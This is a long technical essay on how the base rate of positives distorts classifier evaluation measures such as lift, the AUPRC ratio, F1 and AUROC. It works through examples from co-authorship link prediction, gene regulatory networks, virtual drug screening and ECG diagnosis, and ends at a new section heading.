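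This is also why the number of positives is a poor substitute for the base rate. Zhu and Slonim (2025), in *Improved gene regulatory network inference from single cell data with dropout augmentation*, use the AUPRC ratio as their main score and list the number of true links in each dataset. With one source of reference links, an established method called GENIE3 scores 1.98 on a dataset with 5,149 true links and 7.02 on one with 154. Rarer positives may not explain the higher score. A dataset with fewer true links may also have far fewer possible links, so its base rate could be the same or even higher. The datasets also come from different kinds of cell, and some may be easier.

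### The AUPRC ratio can rise without limit

Averaging over the whole precision-recall curve removes the need to choose a list length, but not the dependence on the base rate. Williams holds recall fixed and calculates how precision changes with the base rate. For the invented ranking, write t for recall. FPR is t², and precision at that recall is

π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·t²) = π / (π + (1 − π)·t)

AUPRC is the average of this expression as t runs from 0 to 1. Integrating it and dividing by π gives

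AUPRC/π = ln(1/π) / (1 − π)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula produced the last column of the table. For rare events, the denominator is close to 1, and each tenfold fall in the base rate adds about 2.3 to the ratio. The growth is slow, but it never stops. At a base rate of one in a million, the same mediocre ranking would have an AUPRC ratio of 13.8.

The top of the ranking also counts for more of the average when the event is rarer. The first tenth of the positives found contributes 14% of the invented ranking's AUPRC when half the cases are positive, and two-thirds when the base rate is 0.1%. AUPRC therefore emphasizes different parts of the ranking in datasets with different base rates, even though it is calculated the same way.

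As with lists, the result depends on the shape of the ROC curve near the origin. For a very rare event, the AUPRC ratio is approximately the likelihood ratio averaged over all levels of recall. If that average is finite, the ratio levels off. For classifier B, which has two randomly ordered groups, it levels off at about 13.3. For the invented ranking, the average is infinite because the likelihood ratio grows too fast near the top. Real test sets contain a finite number of cases, so nobody can observe the curve all the way to its origin. The logarithmic formula is an illustration, not a rule for correcting published scores.

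This example is still enough to show that the AUPRC ratio can put rankings in the wrong order. A better ranking, with FPR = TPR³, catches more positives than the invented ranking at every false positive rate between 0 and 1 and has an AUROC of 0.75. Its AUPRC ratio is 4.2 on a dataset with 10% positives, while the worse ranking scores 4.65 on a dataset with 1% positives and 6.91 on one with 0.1%. The same reversal occurs with lists as long as the number of positives, where the better ranking has a lift of 4.0 at a base rate of 10% and the worse one has 9.6 at 1%.

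In the stock-price forecasts that Singh reported, the AUPRC ratio fell from 5.8 to 2.3 as the base rate rose from 0.37% to 1.43%. As a rough comparison, the formula gives a fall from 5.6 to 4.3 for the invented ranking over the same range, even though that ranking gets no worse. This suggests that the base rate could explain a substantial part of the decline in the forecasts' ratio but probably not all of it, although a ranking with a differently shaped curve would give a different answer.

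### The objection to using random guessing as a baseline

In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) consider normalising AUPRC by its value for random guessing but reject the idea, mainly because the range of possible scores would still depend on the base rate. They argue that having the same range on every dataset is "necessary, though not sufficient" for meaningful comparison of a measure's values across datasets.

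The ratio fails this requirement, since its maximum is 1/π. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists the share of anomalies in several common benchmarks. The share ranges from 0.19% in a collection of time series to 90% in an image-recognition test, which treats one class of images as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The highest possible AUPRC ratio is therefore about 526 for the time series and 1.11 for the images.

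The highest possible ratio can differ even within one set of images. In MVTec, an industrial inspection benchmark, 73% of the test images show a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective. A method that perfectly identifies defective images has an AUPRC ratio of 1.4, and one that perfectly identifies defective pixels has a ratio of 30. Hermary and colleagues confirm by simulation that the AUPRC of random guessing rises roughly in line with the share of anomalies, and they say this makes deviations from random performance easy to quantify. They are right, but those deviations are not necessarily comparable between datasets.

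Boyd and colleagues also object that a normalised score could be negative for a ranking worse than chance. A ratio of two positive numbers cannot be negative, so they evidently had subtraction in mind. Zimek recommends a score of that kind:

adjusted score = (score − π) / (1 − π)

The adjusted score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Zimek applies the adjustment to average precision, and to precision in the top n places when there are at least n outliers. He calls it "strictly necessary" for comparing datasets with different proportions of outliers, and *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) repeats the advice.

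Adjusted AUPRC gives random guessing and perfect ranking the same values at every base rate, but the values in between still depend on the base rate. At base rates of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the invented ranking has adjusted AUPRCs of 0.39, 0.17, 0.037 and 0.006. Its AUPRC ratio rises fivefold over the same range. As the event becomes rarer, the ratio therefore makes the ranking look better and the adjusted score makes it look much worse, although its ability to separate positives from negatives has not changed.

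### The case for lift when resources are limited

Shmueli's defence of lift starts from how people use a ranking. A spam filter must classify every message, and an emergency department ranks its patients but eventually treats all of them. But a marketer with a budget for 1,000 calls acts only on the top 1,000 names, so mistakes further down the list do not matter, although they lower AUROC.

An example with 24 cases, half of them positive, shows how this can affect the choice of model. Shmueli swaps two pairs of cases in the original ranking, which raises the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.951. But someone who can act on only six cases finds six positives with the original ranking and five with the new one. Random selection would find three on average, so the original ranking, which is more useful here, has the higher lift (2.0 versus 1.67) despite its lower AUROC.

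This argument is sound for a single population. When the number of cases to act on and the base rate are both fixed, lift is the number of hits divided by a constant, so the model with the highest lift finds the most positives.

The constant changes with the population. Suppose the marketer uses the invented ranking to make 1,000 calls in each of two cities of 100,000 people. In the first city, 10% of people would accept the offer. The calls reach 636 of them, compared with 100 for random calls, so lift is 6.4. In the second, only 0.1% would accept. The calls reach 10 of them, compared with 1 for random calls, so lift is 10. Lift is higher in the second city, even though the marketer gains only 9 customers over random calling there, compared with 536 in the first.

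Even the choice between models may not carry over to another population with the same base rate. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, note that when people can handle only a fixed number of cases, changing the size of the pool may change which classifier is best. They describe two rankings of 100 cases, half of them positive. One puts 20 sure positives at the top, the other puts 20 sure negatives at the bottom, and both order the rest at random.

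A team that can handle 40 of the 100 cases does better with the ranking that puts sure positives at the top, which finds 27.5 positives on average, than with the one that puts sure negatives at the bottom, which finds 25. If the pool shrinks to 50 cases with the same mix, the second ranking does better, finding all 25 positives while the first finds about 21. The base rate is 50% in both pools, but the better ranking changes because the team now handles 80% of the list instead of 40%.

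## How has the ratio been used to compare datasets in published research?

Studies that report precision relative to random guessing usually also report the base rate. Multiplying the ratio by the base rate gives the raw precision, so readers can often check how much of the difference between published ratios comes from different base rates. Examples from four fields show the uses and limits of this check.

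### Predicting scientific collaborations

Link prediction means forecasting which new connections will appear in a network. In *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004) tested it on co-authorship in five sections of an online archive of physics papers. They used papers from 1994–1996 to predict which scientists would write together for the first time in 1997–1999. Each case was a pair of scientists who had not yet collaborated and who each had at least three papers in each period.

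Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg scored each predictor's ranking of researcher pairs by its factor improvement over random. This is the same calculation as the early precision ratio in biology, with new collaborations as the positives. Many collaborations begin for reasons that cannot be seen in any network, such as a move to another institution, so every predictor has low raw precision. For this reason, they divided precision by the success rate of random guessing.

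One of the most successful predictors, Adamic/Adar, scores a pair by the co-authors they share and gives more weight to shared co-authors who have few other collaborators. The last column of this table multiplies its published factor by the random success rate:

| Network | New collaborations | Random success rate | Factor over random | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 5,751 | 0.475% | 16.8 | 8.0% |
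| Condensed matter | 1,150 | 0.147% | 54.8 | 8.1% |
| General relativity | 400 | 0.341% | 30.1 | 10.3% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 3,294 | 0.207% | 33.3 | 6.9% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 1,576 | 0.153% | 50.5 | 7.7% |

The highest ratio of precision to random guessing is 3.3 times the lowest, but the highest precision is only 1.5 times the lowest. About 8% of the predictions were correct in both astrophysics and condensed matter, so almost all of the difference between their ratios, 16.8 and 54.8, comes from their different base rates.

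The predictor did better on the condensed matter network than on the astrophysics one, although its precision was about 8% on both. Because each list is as long as the number of positives, recall equals precision, so the predictor also found about 8% of the new collaborations in each network. At that same recall, it wrongly flagged 0.44% of the negatives in astrophysics but only 0.14% in condensed matter. Here the factor correctly ranks the condensed matter result higher, while the raw precision hides the difference.

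Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg suggest that astrophysics may be a "difficult" dataset, because all the methods have low factors over random guessing on it and none beats a simple count of shared co-authors. The comparison at equal recall supports this suggestion, at least for Adamic/Adar at that point in the ranking.

When two networks differ in recall, as most pairs do, the factor can easily mislead. The highest factor that any predictor achieved was 54.8 in condensed matter and 47.1 in general relativity. However, the general-relativity result had a precision and recall of 16%, twice those in condensed matter, with a false positive rate that was also about twice as high (0.29% against 0.14%). If the condensed-matter list were extended to the same false positive rate, it would reach 16% recall only if the ratio of true to false positives in the added stretch were about 90% of the ratio in the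 original list. Rankings usually get worse faster than that, so the general-relativity result is probably better despite its lower factor. Some luck may be involved, since that result rests on only 64 hits (16% of 400 collaborations) and was the best of about fifty predictor settings.

The paper also averages each predictor's factor over the five networks. Dividing by the base rate can't change the order of predictors on one network, but it can change the order of their averages, because the networks where collaborations are rarest get the most weight. For example, two predictors use the Katz measure, which counts the paths between two authors and gives less weight to longer ones. One version counts repeated collaborations and has an average factor of 34.9. The other first removes weak links from the network and averages 34.2. Averaging precision instead reverses the order, with 7.5% for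 the first version and 7.9% for the second. Both gaps are too small to show which version is better.

The factors differ far more when the collections differ in breadth. Predictions based on the number of shared co-authors were 6.1 times as precise as random guessing on papers from two conferences in theoretical computer science, 71.2 times on the five physics sections merged into one, and 147.0 times on Citeseer, a database of papers from across the web. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg explain that random guessing is easy to beat in a diverse collection because it usually pairs people from different fields.

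Suppose five fields have equal numbers of authors and nobody collaborates across fields. Merging the fields leaves the number of new collaborations unchanged but multiplies the number of possible pairs by about five. A predictor that never pairs people from different fields can make the same predictions with the same precision, yet its factor will be about five times as high. Merging lowers the base rate, but it also adds negatives that are unusually easy to reject. The paper gives no random success rates for the wider collections, so the precision behind the factors of 71.2 and 147.0 is unknown.

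### Reconstructing gene networks

BEELINE, published in 2020, is a widely used benchmark for methods that infer which genes control which others. It compares twelve methods, using the AUPRC ratio on simulated data and the early precision ratio on data from real cells. Some of its simulated networks are invented, and others copy published models of how particular tissues develop. Tong and Pang (2026), in *FlowGRN*, list the densities of these networks, which set the highest possible ratios:

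| Simulated network | Density | Highest possible ratio | Median AUPRC ratios in BEELINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long linear chain | 6% | 17 | above 5 for seven methods |
| Three-way branching | 31% | 3.2 | below 2 for every method |
| Spinal cord development | 23% | 4.3 | above 2.5 for three methods |
| Sex determination | 22% | 4.6 | 1.4 at best |
| Cortex development | 56% | 1.8 | above 1 for only four methods |

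(These densities include links from a gene to itself, which BEELINE leaves out, so the ceilings are approximate.)

A ratio of 5 on the long chain is an AUPRC of about 0.3, while a ratio of 1.9 on the three-way branching network would be an AUPRC of about 0.6. The ratios alone can't establish that the branching network is harder to reconstruct. The BEELINE paper described four of the invented networks as progressively harder to infer, ending with this one. From the first of those networks to the last, density rises from 17% to 31% and the highest possible ratio falls from 6.0 to 3.2. The later networks may well be harder, but their ratios would probably have been lower even if they weren't. For the cortex model, the paper suggested that high density might explain the poor scores.

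Comparing the spinal cord and sex determination models is fairer because their densities are almost equal. The ratios above 2.5 for the spinal cord model and the best ratio of 1.4 for the sex determination model therefore reflect a real difference in AUPRC, roughly 0.6 against 0.3.

BEELINE's reference networks for real cells come from laboratory experiments and databases. Among the networks specific to one cell type, density ranged from 8% to 58%, and no method had an early precision ratio above 1.5. At a density of 58%, the maximum ratio is 1.7, so 1.5 would be close to perfect. At 8%, the maximum is 12.5, and a ratio near 1 means the method did little better than guessing.

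Researchers still use both ratios. Tong and Pang tested nine methods on BEELINE's real-cell data with newer and much sparser reference networks. *FlowGRN+* (2026), a companion paper, uses the early precision ratio too. One of the nine methods, LEAP, looks for genes whose activity rises and falls together after a time lag. Its published ratios and the network sizes are enough to recover the number of correct links:

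| Cells | True links | Density | LEAP's ratio | Correct links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic stem cells | 20,007 | 1.2% | 0.94 | about 230 | 1.1% |
| Human liver cells | 16,915 | 1.2% | 1.84 | about 360 | 2.1% |
| Mouse blood stem cells (one lineage) | 676 | 0.14% | 3.20 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Mouse embryonic stem cells | 139 | 0.055% | 38.97 | 3 | 2.2% |

LEAP's ratio is 21 times higher for mouse embryonic stem cells than for human liver cells, although its precision is nearly the same. As with the physicists, equal precision at a lower base rate is some evidence of a better ranking. But the embryonic stem cells' ratio of 38.97 comes from three correct links, when random guessing would find 0.08 on average. Each correct link adds about 13 to the ratio, so one fewer would have given 26 and one more 52. For the mouse blood stem cells, three correct links give a ratio of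 only 3.20, because that list is longer and the true links are less rare.

On the mouse embryonic stem cells, the method GENIE3 has a mean ratio of 3.90 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.28. By the same arithmetic, that is three correct links in total. Tong and Pang's own method, FlowGRN, found none and scored zero.

Tong and Pang warn that the early precision ratio is sensitive to the number of true links, especially in sparse networks. Their main summary avoids this problem by counting how often each method comes first or second on a dataset, since all methods face the same base rate there. They do compare datasets when they attribute FlowGRN's weaker results on two of them to the small number of cells (383 and 421). But the liver dataset has only 425 cells, and FlowGRN came second there by both measures. The explanation may still be right, but a score that changes by 13 points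 with a single link is weak evidence for it.

Some researchers fix the length of the list instead. *Bridging Graph and Pairwise Learning for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) computes the early precision ratio from the top 100 links in every dataset and uses plain AUPRC as its main measure. A fixed length keeps the list from shrinking as positives become rarer, but the divisor, the precision of random guessing, still falls. On Tong and Pang's networks, one correct link among the 100 would add 18 to the ratio for mouse embryonic stem cells and 0.9 for liver cells.

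Comparing ratios from different papers can also introduce a base-rate difference even when the network is the same. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) compares the AUPRC ratios of a new method with those that BEELINE originally published for the same synthetic networks. In one test, the method is given half of the true links and has to predict the other half. If the known links are excluded from the cases being scored, the density of the three-way branching network falls from 31% to about 19%, and the highest possible ratio rises from 3.2 to 5.4. The new and old ratios are on the same scale only if both use the same set of cases.

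### Screening for drugs

Drug researchers have changed the formula more than most. Their usual enrichment factor cannot exceed about 62 on the DUD-E benchmark, far below the roughly 1,000 that Brocidiacono and colleagues consider useful.

Adding decoys to a benchmark would raise the maximum possible enrichment. To allow an enrichment of 1,000, a benchmark would need 999 decoys for every active compound, or almost 100,000 decoys for a set of 100 actives. Brocidiacono and colleagues point out that such a benchmark would take too long to run. Many of the decoys would also bind to the protein by chance but be labeled inactive, since researchers usually assume that decoys are inactive without testing them.

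The Bayes enrichment factor is an alternative formula based on the fact that lift equals the true positive rate divided by the share of cases flagged. The usual formula in effect estimates that share from the benchmark's mixture, in which active compounds are far more common than in a real library, while the Bayes version estimates it from random compounds alone. The result approximates the lift the program would have in a large library where almost nothing binds.

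The highest possible value is now one divided by the fraction selected, or 1,000 for the top 0.1%. Brocidiacono and colleagues applied both formulas to existing results from DUD-E. Vina and Vinardo are conventional scoring methods. The others are neural networks, which can rank compounds by predicted binding strength (affinity) or by how plausible the predicted fit is (pose). The figures are medians over the benchmark's protein targets:

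| Model | Top 1%, usual | Top 1%, Bayes | Top 0.1%, usual | Top 0.1%, Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vina | 7.0 | 7.7 | 11 | 12 |
| Vinardo | 11 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| General (affinity) | 12 | 13 | 20 | 26 |
| General (pose) | 10 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Dense (affinity) | 18 | 21 | 32 | 55 |
| Dense (pose) | 21 | 23 | 42 | 77 |
| Default (affinity) | 15 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Default (pose) | 16 | 19 | 32 | 45 |

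The two formulas differ most for the best models. In the top 0.1%, Vina's score barely changes, but Dense (pose)'s nearly doubles, and its 95% confidence intervals under the two formulas (37 to 45 and 59 to 84) don't overlap. On a target with the average proportion of active compounds, an enrichment of 42 means that about two-thirds of the selected compounds are active, which leaves little room for a higher score. Dense (pose) scores 3.8 times as high as Vina by the usual formula and 6.4 times as high by the Bayes formula.

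The ceiling can also hide differences between good models. Three of them have the same usual enrichment of 32 in the top 0.1%, but their Bayes enrichments are 55, 50 and 45. The confidence intervals of those three overlap, so the differences may be due to chance.

The Bayes formula removes the effect of each benchmark's share of active compounds, which makes enrichments easier to compare across benchmarks. The comparison still has to use the same selected fraction, and the random compounds should come from the same region of chemical space as the active ones. The estimates can also still be noisy. With 1,000 random compounds, the formula can give an enrichment of 1,000 only if the cutoff is so high that just one random compound reaches it. Brocidiacono and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by the lower end of its confidence interval.

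### Reading heart tracings

Medical papers often use the ratio to explain AUPRC to readers who may not know what counts as a good value. In *CODE-II*, Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than two million electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from a Brazilian telehealth service. The network covers 66 diagnostic classes, from a normal tracing to rare disorders, and the test set contains 8,475 tracings that several cardiologists reviewed.

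Because the classes differ so much in frequency, the paper reports each class's base rate beside its AUPRC and gives an example of how to read the two together. It treats an AUPRC of 0.60 as strong for a class with 5% positives, because that is 12 times better than random. For a class with 50% positives, it says the same AUPRC suggests a modest gain, because it is only 1.2 times better than random.

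That verdict on the second class is correct, but a ratio of 1.2 is better than it sounds, because the maximum is 2 when half the cases are positive. An AUPRC of 0.60 is then 20% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score, compared with 58% when 5% of cases are positive. The result with half the cases positive is therefore weaker, but the ratios of 12 and 1.2 don't mean that one model ranks its cases ten times better than the other.

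The curves from the previous section, on which FPR is a power of TPR, give a rough idea of the real gap. On a curve of this kind, an AUPRC of 0.60 requires an AUROC of about 0.86 at a base rate of 5%, but only about 0.59 at 50%. If each ranking kept its ROC curve and the base rate changed, the AUPRC ratios would be:

| Ranking | Ratio at 5% positives | Ratio at 50% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Better (AUROC 0.86) | 12 | 1.8 |
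| Worse (AUROC 0.59) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Most of the fall from 12 to 1.2 would happen even if the better ranking were used for both classes, because its ratio would drop from 12 to 1.8. A fair comparison uses the same base rate for both rankings, comparing 12 with 1.6 or 1.8 with 1.2. Curves of other shapes would give different numbers.

The network's actual results show how strange a league table of ratios would look. The paper gives AUPRC and base rate for these classes, and the ratios follow by division:

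| Class | Base rate | AUPRC | AUPRC ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tracing | 40.1% | 0.931 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) | 2.6% | 0.950 | about 37 | about 38 |
| ST-elevation heart attack | 0.4% | 0.647 | about 160 | about 250 |
| Isorhythmic dissociation (a rare rhythm disorder) | 0.3% | 0.074 | about 25 | about 330 |

The network's average precision is 7% for isorhythmic dissociation, a rare disorder, and 93% for normal tracings. The ratio is nevertheless about ten times higher for the disorder, which wrongly suggests that the network is better at finding it than at recognising a normal tracing. Abreu and colleagues avoid this mistake by calling the result for isorhythmic dissociation modest and the result for normal tracings reliable, which is probably how a cardiologist using the network would see them.

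They do support the second judgement by noting that the AUPRC for normal tracings is more than twice the base rate. The ratio is 2.3, and its closeness to the maximum of 2.5 is more informative. That maximum depends on how they assembled the test set. They deliberately included rare diagnoses, so normal tracings make up a smaller share of it than of the tracings the service usually handles. In the full collection, 49.9% of tracings are normal, so the highest possible ratio is 2.0. Even a perfect model would have a lower ratio there than this network has on the test set.

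## Do precision-recall curves solve the problem?

Researchers can publish the precision-recall curve instead of lift, which is precision divided by the precision of random guessing. The curve gives far more information than a single ratio, but it also changes with the base rate. When positives become rarer, the same classifier has a higher lift and a lower curve.

### What the curve adds

Lift at one threshold doesn't show how many events a classifier misses. In an earlier example, two classifiers had the same lift although one missed 20% of the events and the other missed 92%. A precision-recall curve distinguishes such cases because each point gives both precision and recall at one threshold.

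A hospital that has to find 90% of cases can look up 90% on the recall axis and read the precision there. If the precision is 25%, staff will deal with three false alarms for every real case they find. A hospital with fewer staff can start from the precision it needs and use the recall at that point to work out what share of cases it would miss.

Saito and Rehmsmeier used simulations to argue that ROC curves hide this trade-off. One of their classifiers rarely ranks a positive near the bottom but mixes many negatives in at the top. They scored it on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the threshold where it catches 500 positives, it raises about 160 false alarms on the balanced set and 1,600 on the imbalanced one. The ROC curve has the same point in both cases, with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%. Precision is about 75% on the first set and 25% on the second, which a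 user would certainly notice. (Lift rises from 1.5 to 2.6.)

The curve also shows where in the ranking a classifier does well. A second simulated classifier has the same AUROC as the first, 0.8, but it ranks more positives at the very top, so it is clearly better for someone who can follow up only the highest-ranked cases. The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier chose imply that its AUPRC is 0.84 on the balanced set and 0.51 on the imbalanced one, compared with 0.74 and 0.23 for the first.

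### One classifier has many curves

Williams writes precision in terms of r, the number of positives per negative:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r)

Recall doesn't depend on r, so when positives become rarer, every point on the curve stays at the same recall but drops in precision, unless its FPR is zero.

Williams tested this on a whole curve in the experiment described earlier. He used the formula to predict the curve for the test set with r = 0.1 from the curve measured on the set with r = 1. The prediction closely followed the measured curve, and he attributes the remaining differences to the smaller number of positives in the r = 0.1 set.

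The test set's base rate is the one that matters here. Williams points out that changing the share of positives in the training data should shift a probabilistic classifier's scores but not the order in which it ranks the cases, and the curve depends only on that order.

*A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* shows how large the effect can be. The study took one model's predictions of which simulated firms were tax risks and resampled the cases to change the base rate:

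| Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.971 | 0.670 | 67 |
| 5% | about 0.971 | 0.797 | 16 |
| 15% | about 0.971 | 0.894 | 6.0 |
| 20% | about 0.971 | 0.916 | 4.6 |

The last column is calculated by division. The predictions are the same in the top and bottom rows, but the model looks much better at 20% if the rows are compared by AUPRC and much better at 1% if they are compared by the ratio.

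Brabec and colleagues conclude that a precision-recall curve has little value without a stated base rate. In their example from computer security, several research teams might work on the same task with files from the same malware-scanning service. If the teams keep different proportions of harmful files, their curves are not comparable.

### How two classifiers swap places

Brabec and colleagues show that, for both of the numbers people most often use to summarise precision and recall, a change in base rate can alter which model scores higher as well as the scores themselves. A comparison made on one dataset may therefore not hold on another with a different base rate.

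One of these is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of the two values, so a classifier needs both to score well. Substituting Williams's expression for precision gives

F1 = 2·TPR / (TPR + FPR/r + 1)

Suppose that classifier C catches 90% of positives with an FPR of 5%, and classifier D catches 50% with an FPR of 0.2%. Their scores are:

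| Base rate | F1 of C | F1 of D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.29 |

C always has higher recall and D always has higher precision. When positives are common, both classifiers are fairly precise, so C ranks higher because of its better recall. When positives are rare, C's false alarms far outnumber its hits, so D ranks higher. The ranking switches at a base rate of about 5.5%.

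The order of two classifiers ranked by AUPRC can also change with the base rate. Brabec and colleagues find this more surprising because AUPRC covers every threshold. They plot two classifiers' AUPRCs against the base rate, and the order reverses between 10% and 0.1% positives.

Two rankings discussed above illustrate why. Saito and Rehmsmeier's classifier ranks many negatives near the top but has an AUROC of 0.80. The invented ranking with FPR = TPR² has an AUROC of only 0.67 but does better among the highest-ranked cases.

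| Base rate | AUPRC, many negatives near the top | AUPRC, invented ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The two rankings' ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 8%, and the invented ranking is ahead only below that point. As positives become rarer, precision at high FPRs falls close to zero for both rankings, so the part of the precision-recall curve where the invented ranking is ahead makes up more of the total area under the curve.

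If one ranking's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, that ranking has higher precision at every level of recall, whatever the base rate. But if the ROC curves cross, the order can reverse with the base rate, and Brabec and colleagues warn that authors could pick the base rate at which their own method wins.

This problem has come up in link prediction, where *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods on balanced test sets and on sets with ten negatives for every positive. It warns that conclusions from the balanced sets may be wrong because methods can behave differently at the imbalance found in real networks. It recommends computing AUPRC on an imbalanced set.

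### The area that every ranking gets

Boyd and colleagues found that even the worst possible ranking has an AUPRC above zero, and that this minimum depends only on the base rate.

They consider a dataset with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A classifier with 60% recall flags 60 positives. For its precision to be as low as 20%, it would also have to flag 240 negatives, and there are only 200. The lowest possible precision at that recall is 60/260, or 23%. In general,

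precision ≥ π·recall / (1 − π + π·recall)

The lowest curve this formula allows belongs to a ranking that puts every negative above every positive. Integrating over recall gives the area under it:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π)/π

The minimum area under a precision-recall curve is 0.005 at a base rate of 1%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.31 at 50%. If researchers discard negatives until a dataset with 1% positives is balanced, the minimum rises by about 0.3 with no change to the algorithm. The effect is stronger when they measure the area only at high recall, as some medical studies do. On a balanced dataset, the worst possible ranking gets 47% of the available area between 80% and 100% recall.

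This distorts averages over several tasks. Boyd and colleagues describe a film database for which researchers predict several kinds of fact and average the AUPRCs. About half of the candidate facts about gender are true, so AUPRC for that task can't be lower than 0.31. Only about 5% of those about genre are true, so the minimum is about 0.03. A useless model for gender can therefore raise the average more than a fairly good model for genre.

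As a remedy, they subtract the minimum from AUPRC and divide by one minus the minimum, so that scores run from 0 to 1 on every dataset. They say that this reduces the effect of the base rate but does not remove it. Random guessing still has a normalised score of 0.28 when half the cases are positive and 0.005 when 1% are. For rare events, the correction changes very little because the minimum is so small. When the base rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the invented ranking's AUPRC falls by a factor of 6.7 and its normalised score by a factor of 6.5.

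### The dispute over AUPRC and AUROC

Many researchers who study rare events distrust AUROC, even though it stays the same when only the base rate changes and so seems the obvious choice for comparing datasets. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason. FPR divides false alarms by all the negatives, so when negatives are plentiful, many false alarms still give a low FPR. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls AUPRC "far more informative" than AUROC at low prevalence, but acknowledges that AUPRC depends on prevalence. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on a new classification method, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to explain why it prefers AUPRC.

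As part of their evidence, Saito and Rehmsmeier re-analyzed five tools for finding the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. They tested the tools on two datasets. The first has 819 real microRNAs and 11,060 artificial sequences, a base rate of 6.9%. The second has 111 real microRNAs among 13,555 candidates from a worm genome, a base rate of 0.8%.

| Tool | AUROC at 6.9% | AUROC at 0.8% | AUPRC at 6.9% | AUPRC at 0.8% |
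|---|---|---|---|---|
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

Within the first dataset, the table supports the case for precision-recall curves. Four of the tools have AUROCs that look nearly equal, between 0.96 and 0.99, but their AUPRCs range from 0.67 to 0.98. A biologist who has to check predictions in the laboratory would care about that difference.

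AUPRC is much harder to interpret when comparing the two datasets. RNAmicro's AUPRC falls from 0.559 to 0.054, while its AUROC rises slightly. Most of the fall must come from the base rate, which is 8.4 times lower in the second dataset. But AUPRC fell by a factor of about 10, and it would have fallen by less than a factor of 8.4 if the ROC curve had stayed the same. So RNAmicro probably did worse near the top of its ranking on the second dataset, despite its higher AUROC.

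#### The defence of AUROC

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that imbalance does not inflate AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three base rates, but its AUPRC changed drastically. They also tried subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, dividing AUPRC by the base rate, and rescaling AUPRC between random and perfect performance. None of these adjustments removed the dependence on the base rate, because the base rate affects each classifier's AUPRC differently.

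In their view, critics have treated precision as the truth and concluded that AUROC must be misleading. One point on a simulated ROC curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives per positive. Both measures are correct, but the ROC curve describes the classifier, while precision describes the results of using it on a particular population.

Richardson and colleagues accept that the full AUROC can miss differences at the top of a ranking. They recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only low FPRs, such as those up to 10%. The partial AUROC distinguishes Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers, which have equal AUROCs, and still does not change with the base rate. They also compared two real methods for predicting which parts of an antibody touch its target. The better method led by 0.09 in AUPRC, 0.02 in AUROC and 0.07 in partial AUROC.

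The limit on FPR has to suit the task, however. Richardson and colleagues suggest the 10% limit for a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. An FPR of 10% would mean almost 10,000 false alarms, about a hundred times the number of antibodies the researcher can test. A limit near 0.1% would suit this task better.

Their antibody data also show that AUROC does change when someone adds a different kind of negative. When they added negatives at random, AUROC stayed the same and AUPRC fell. When they instead added negatives that scored below every positive, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. Such negatives are easy to reject, so they increase the share of positive–negative pairs that the model orders correctly, but they never appear above a positive and so never reduce its precision. (The AUPRC ratio would rise in this second case, because the base rate falls.)

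Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, likewise see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They agree that a high AUROC does not make a model useful, but say that this is equally true for common and rare events. They object to AUPRC because it mixes how well a model separates positives from negatives with how much its errors matter. It ignores true negatives, although sparing a healthy patient an operation is a benefit. They recommend reporting AUROC together with a separate measure of clinical usefulness, and they reject partial AUROC for the same reason they reject AUPRC.

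They criticize F1 even more strongly. Of the 32 measures they assessed, it was the only one to fail both of their tests. A model with the correct probabilities does not always get the best expected F1, and F1 does not properly weigh the consequences of the two kinds of error.

#### Which mistakes each area counts

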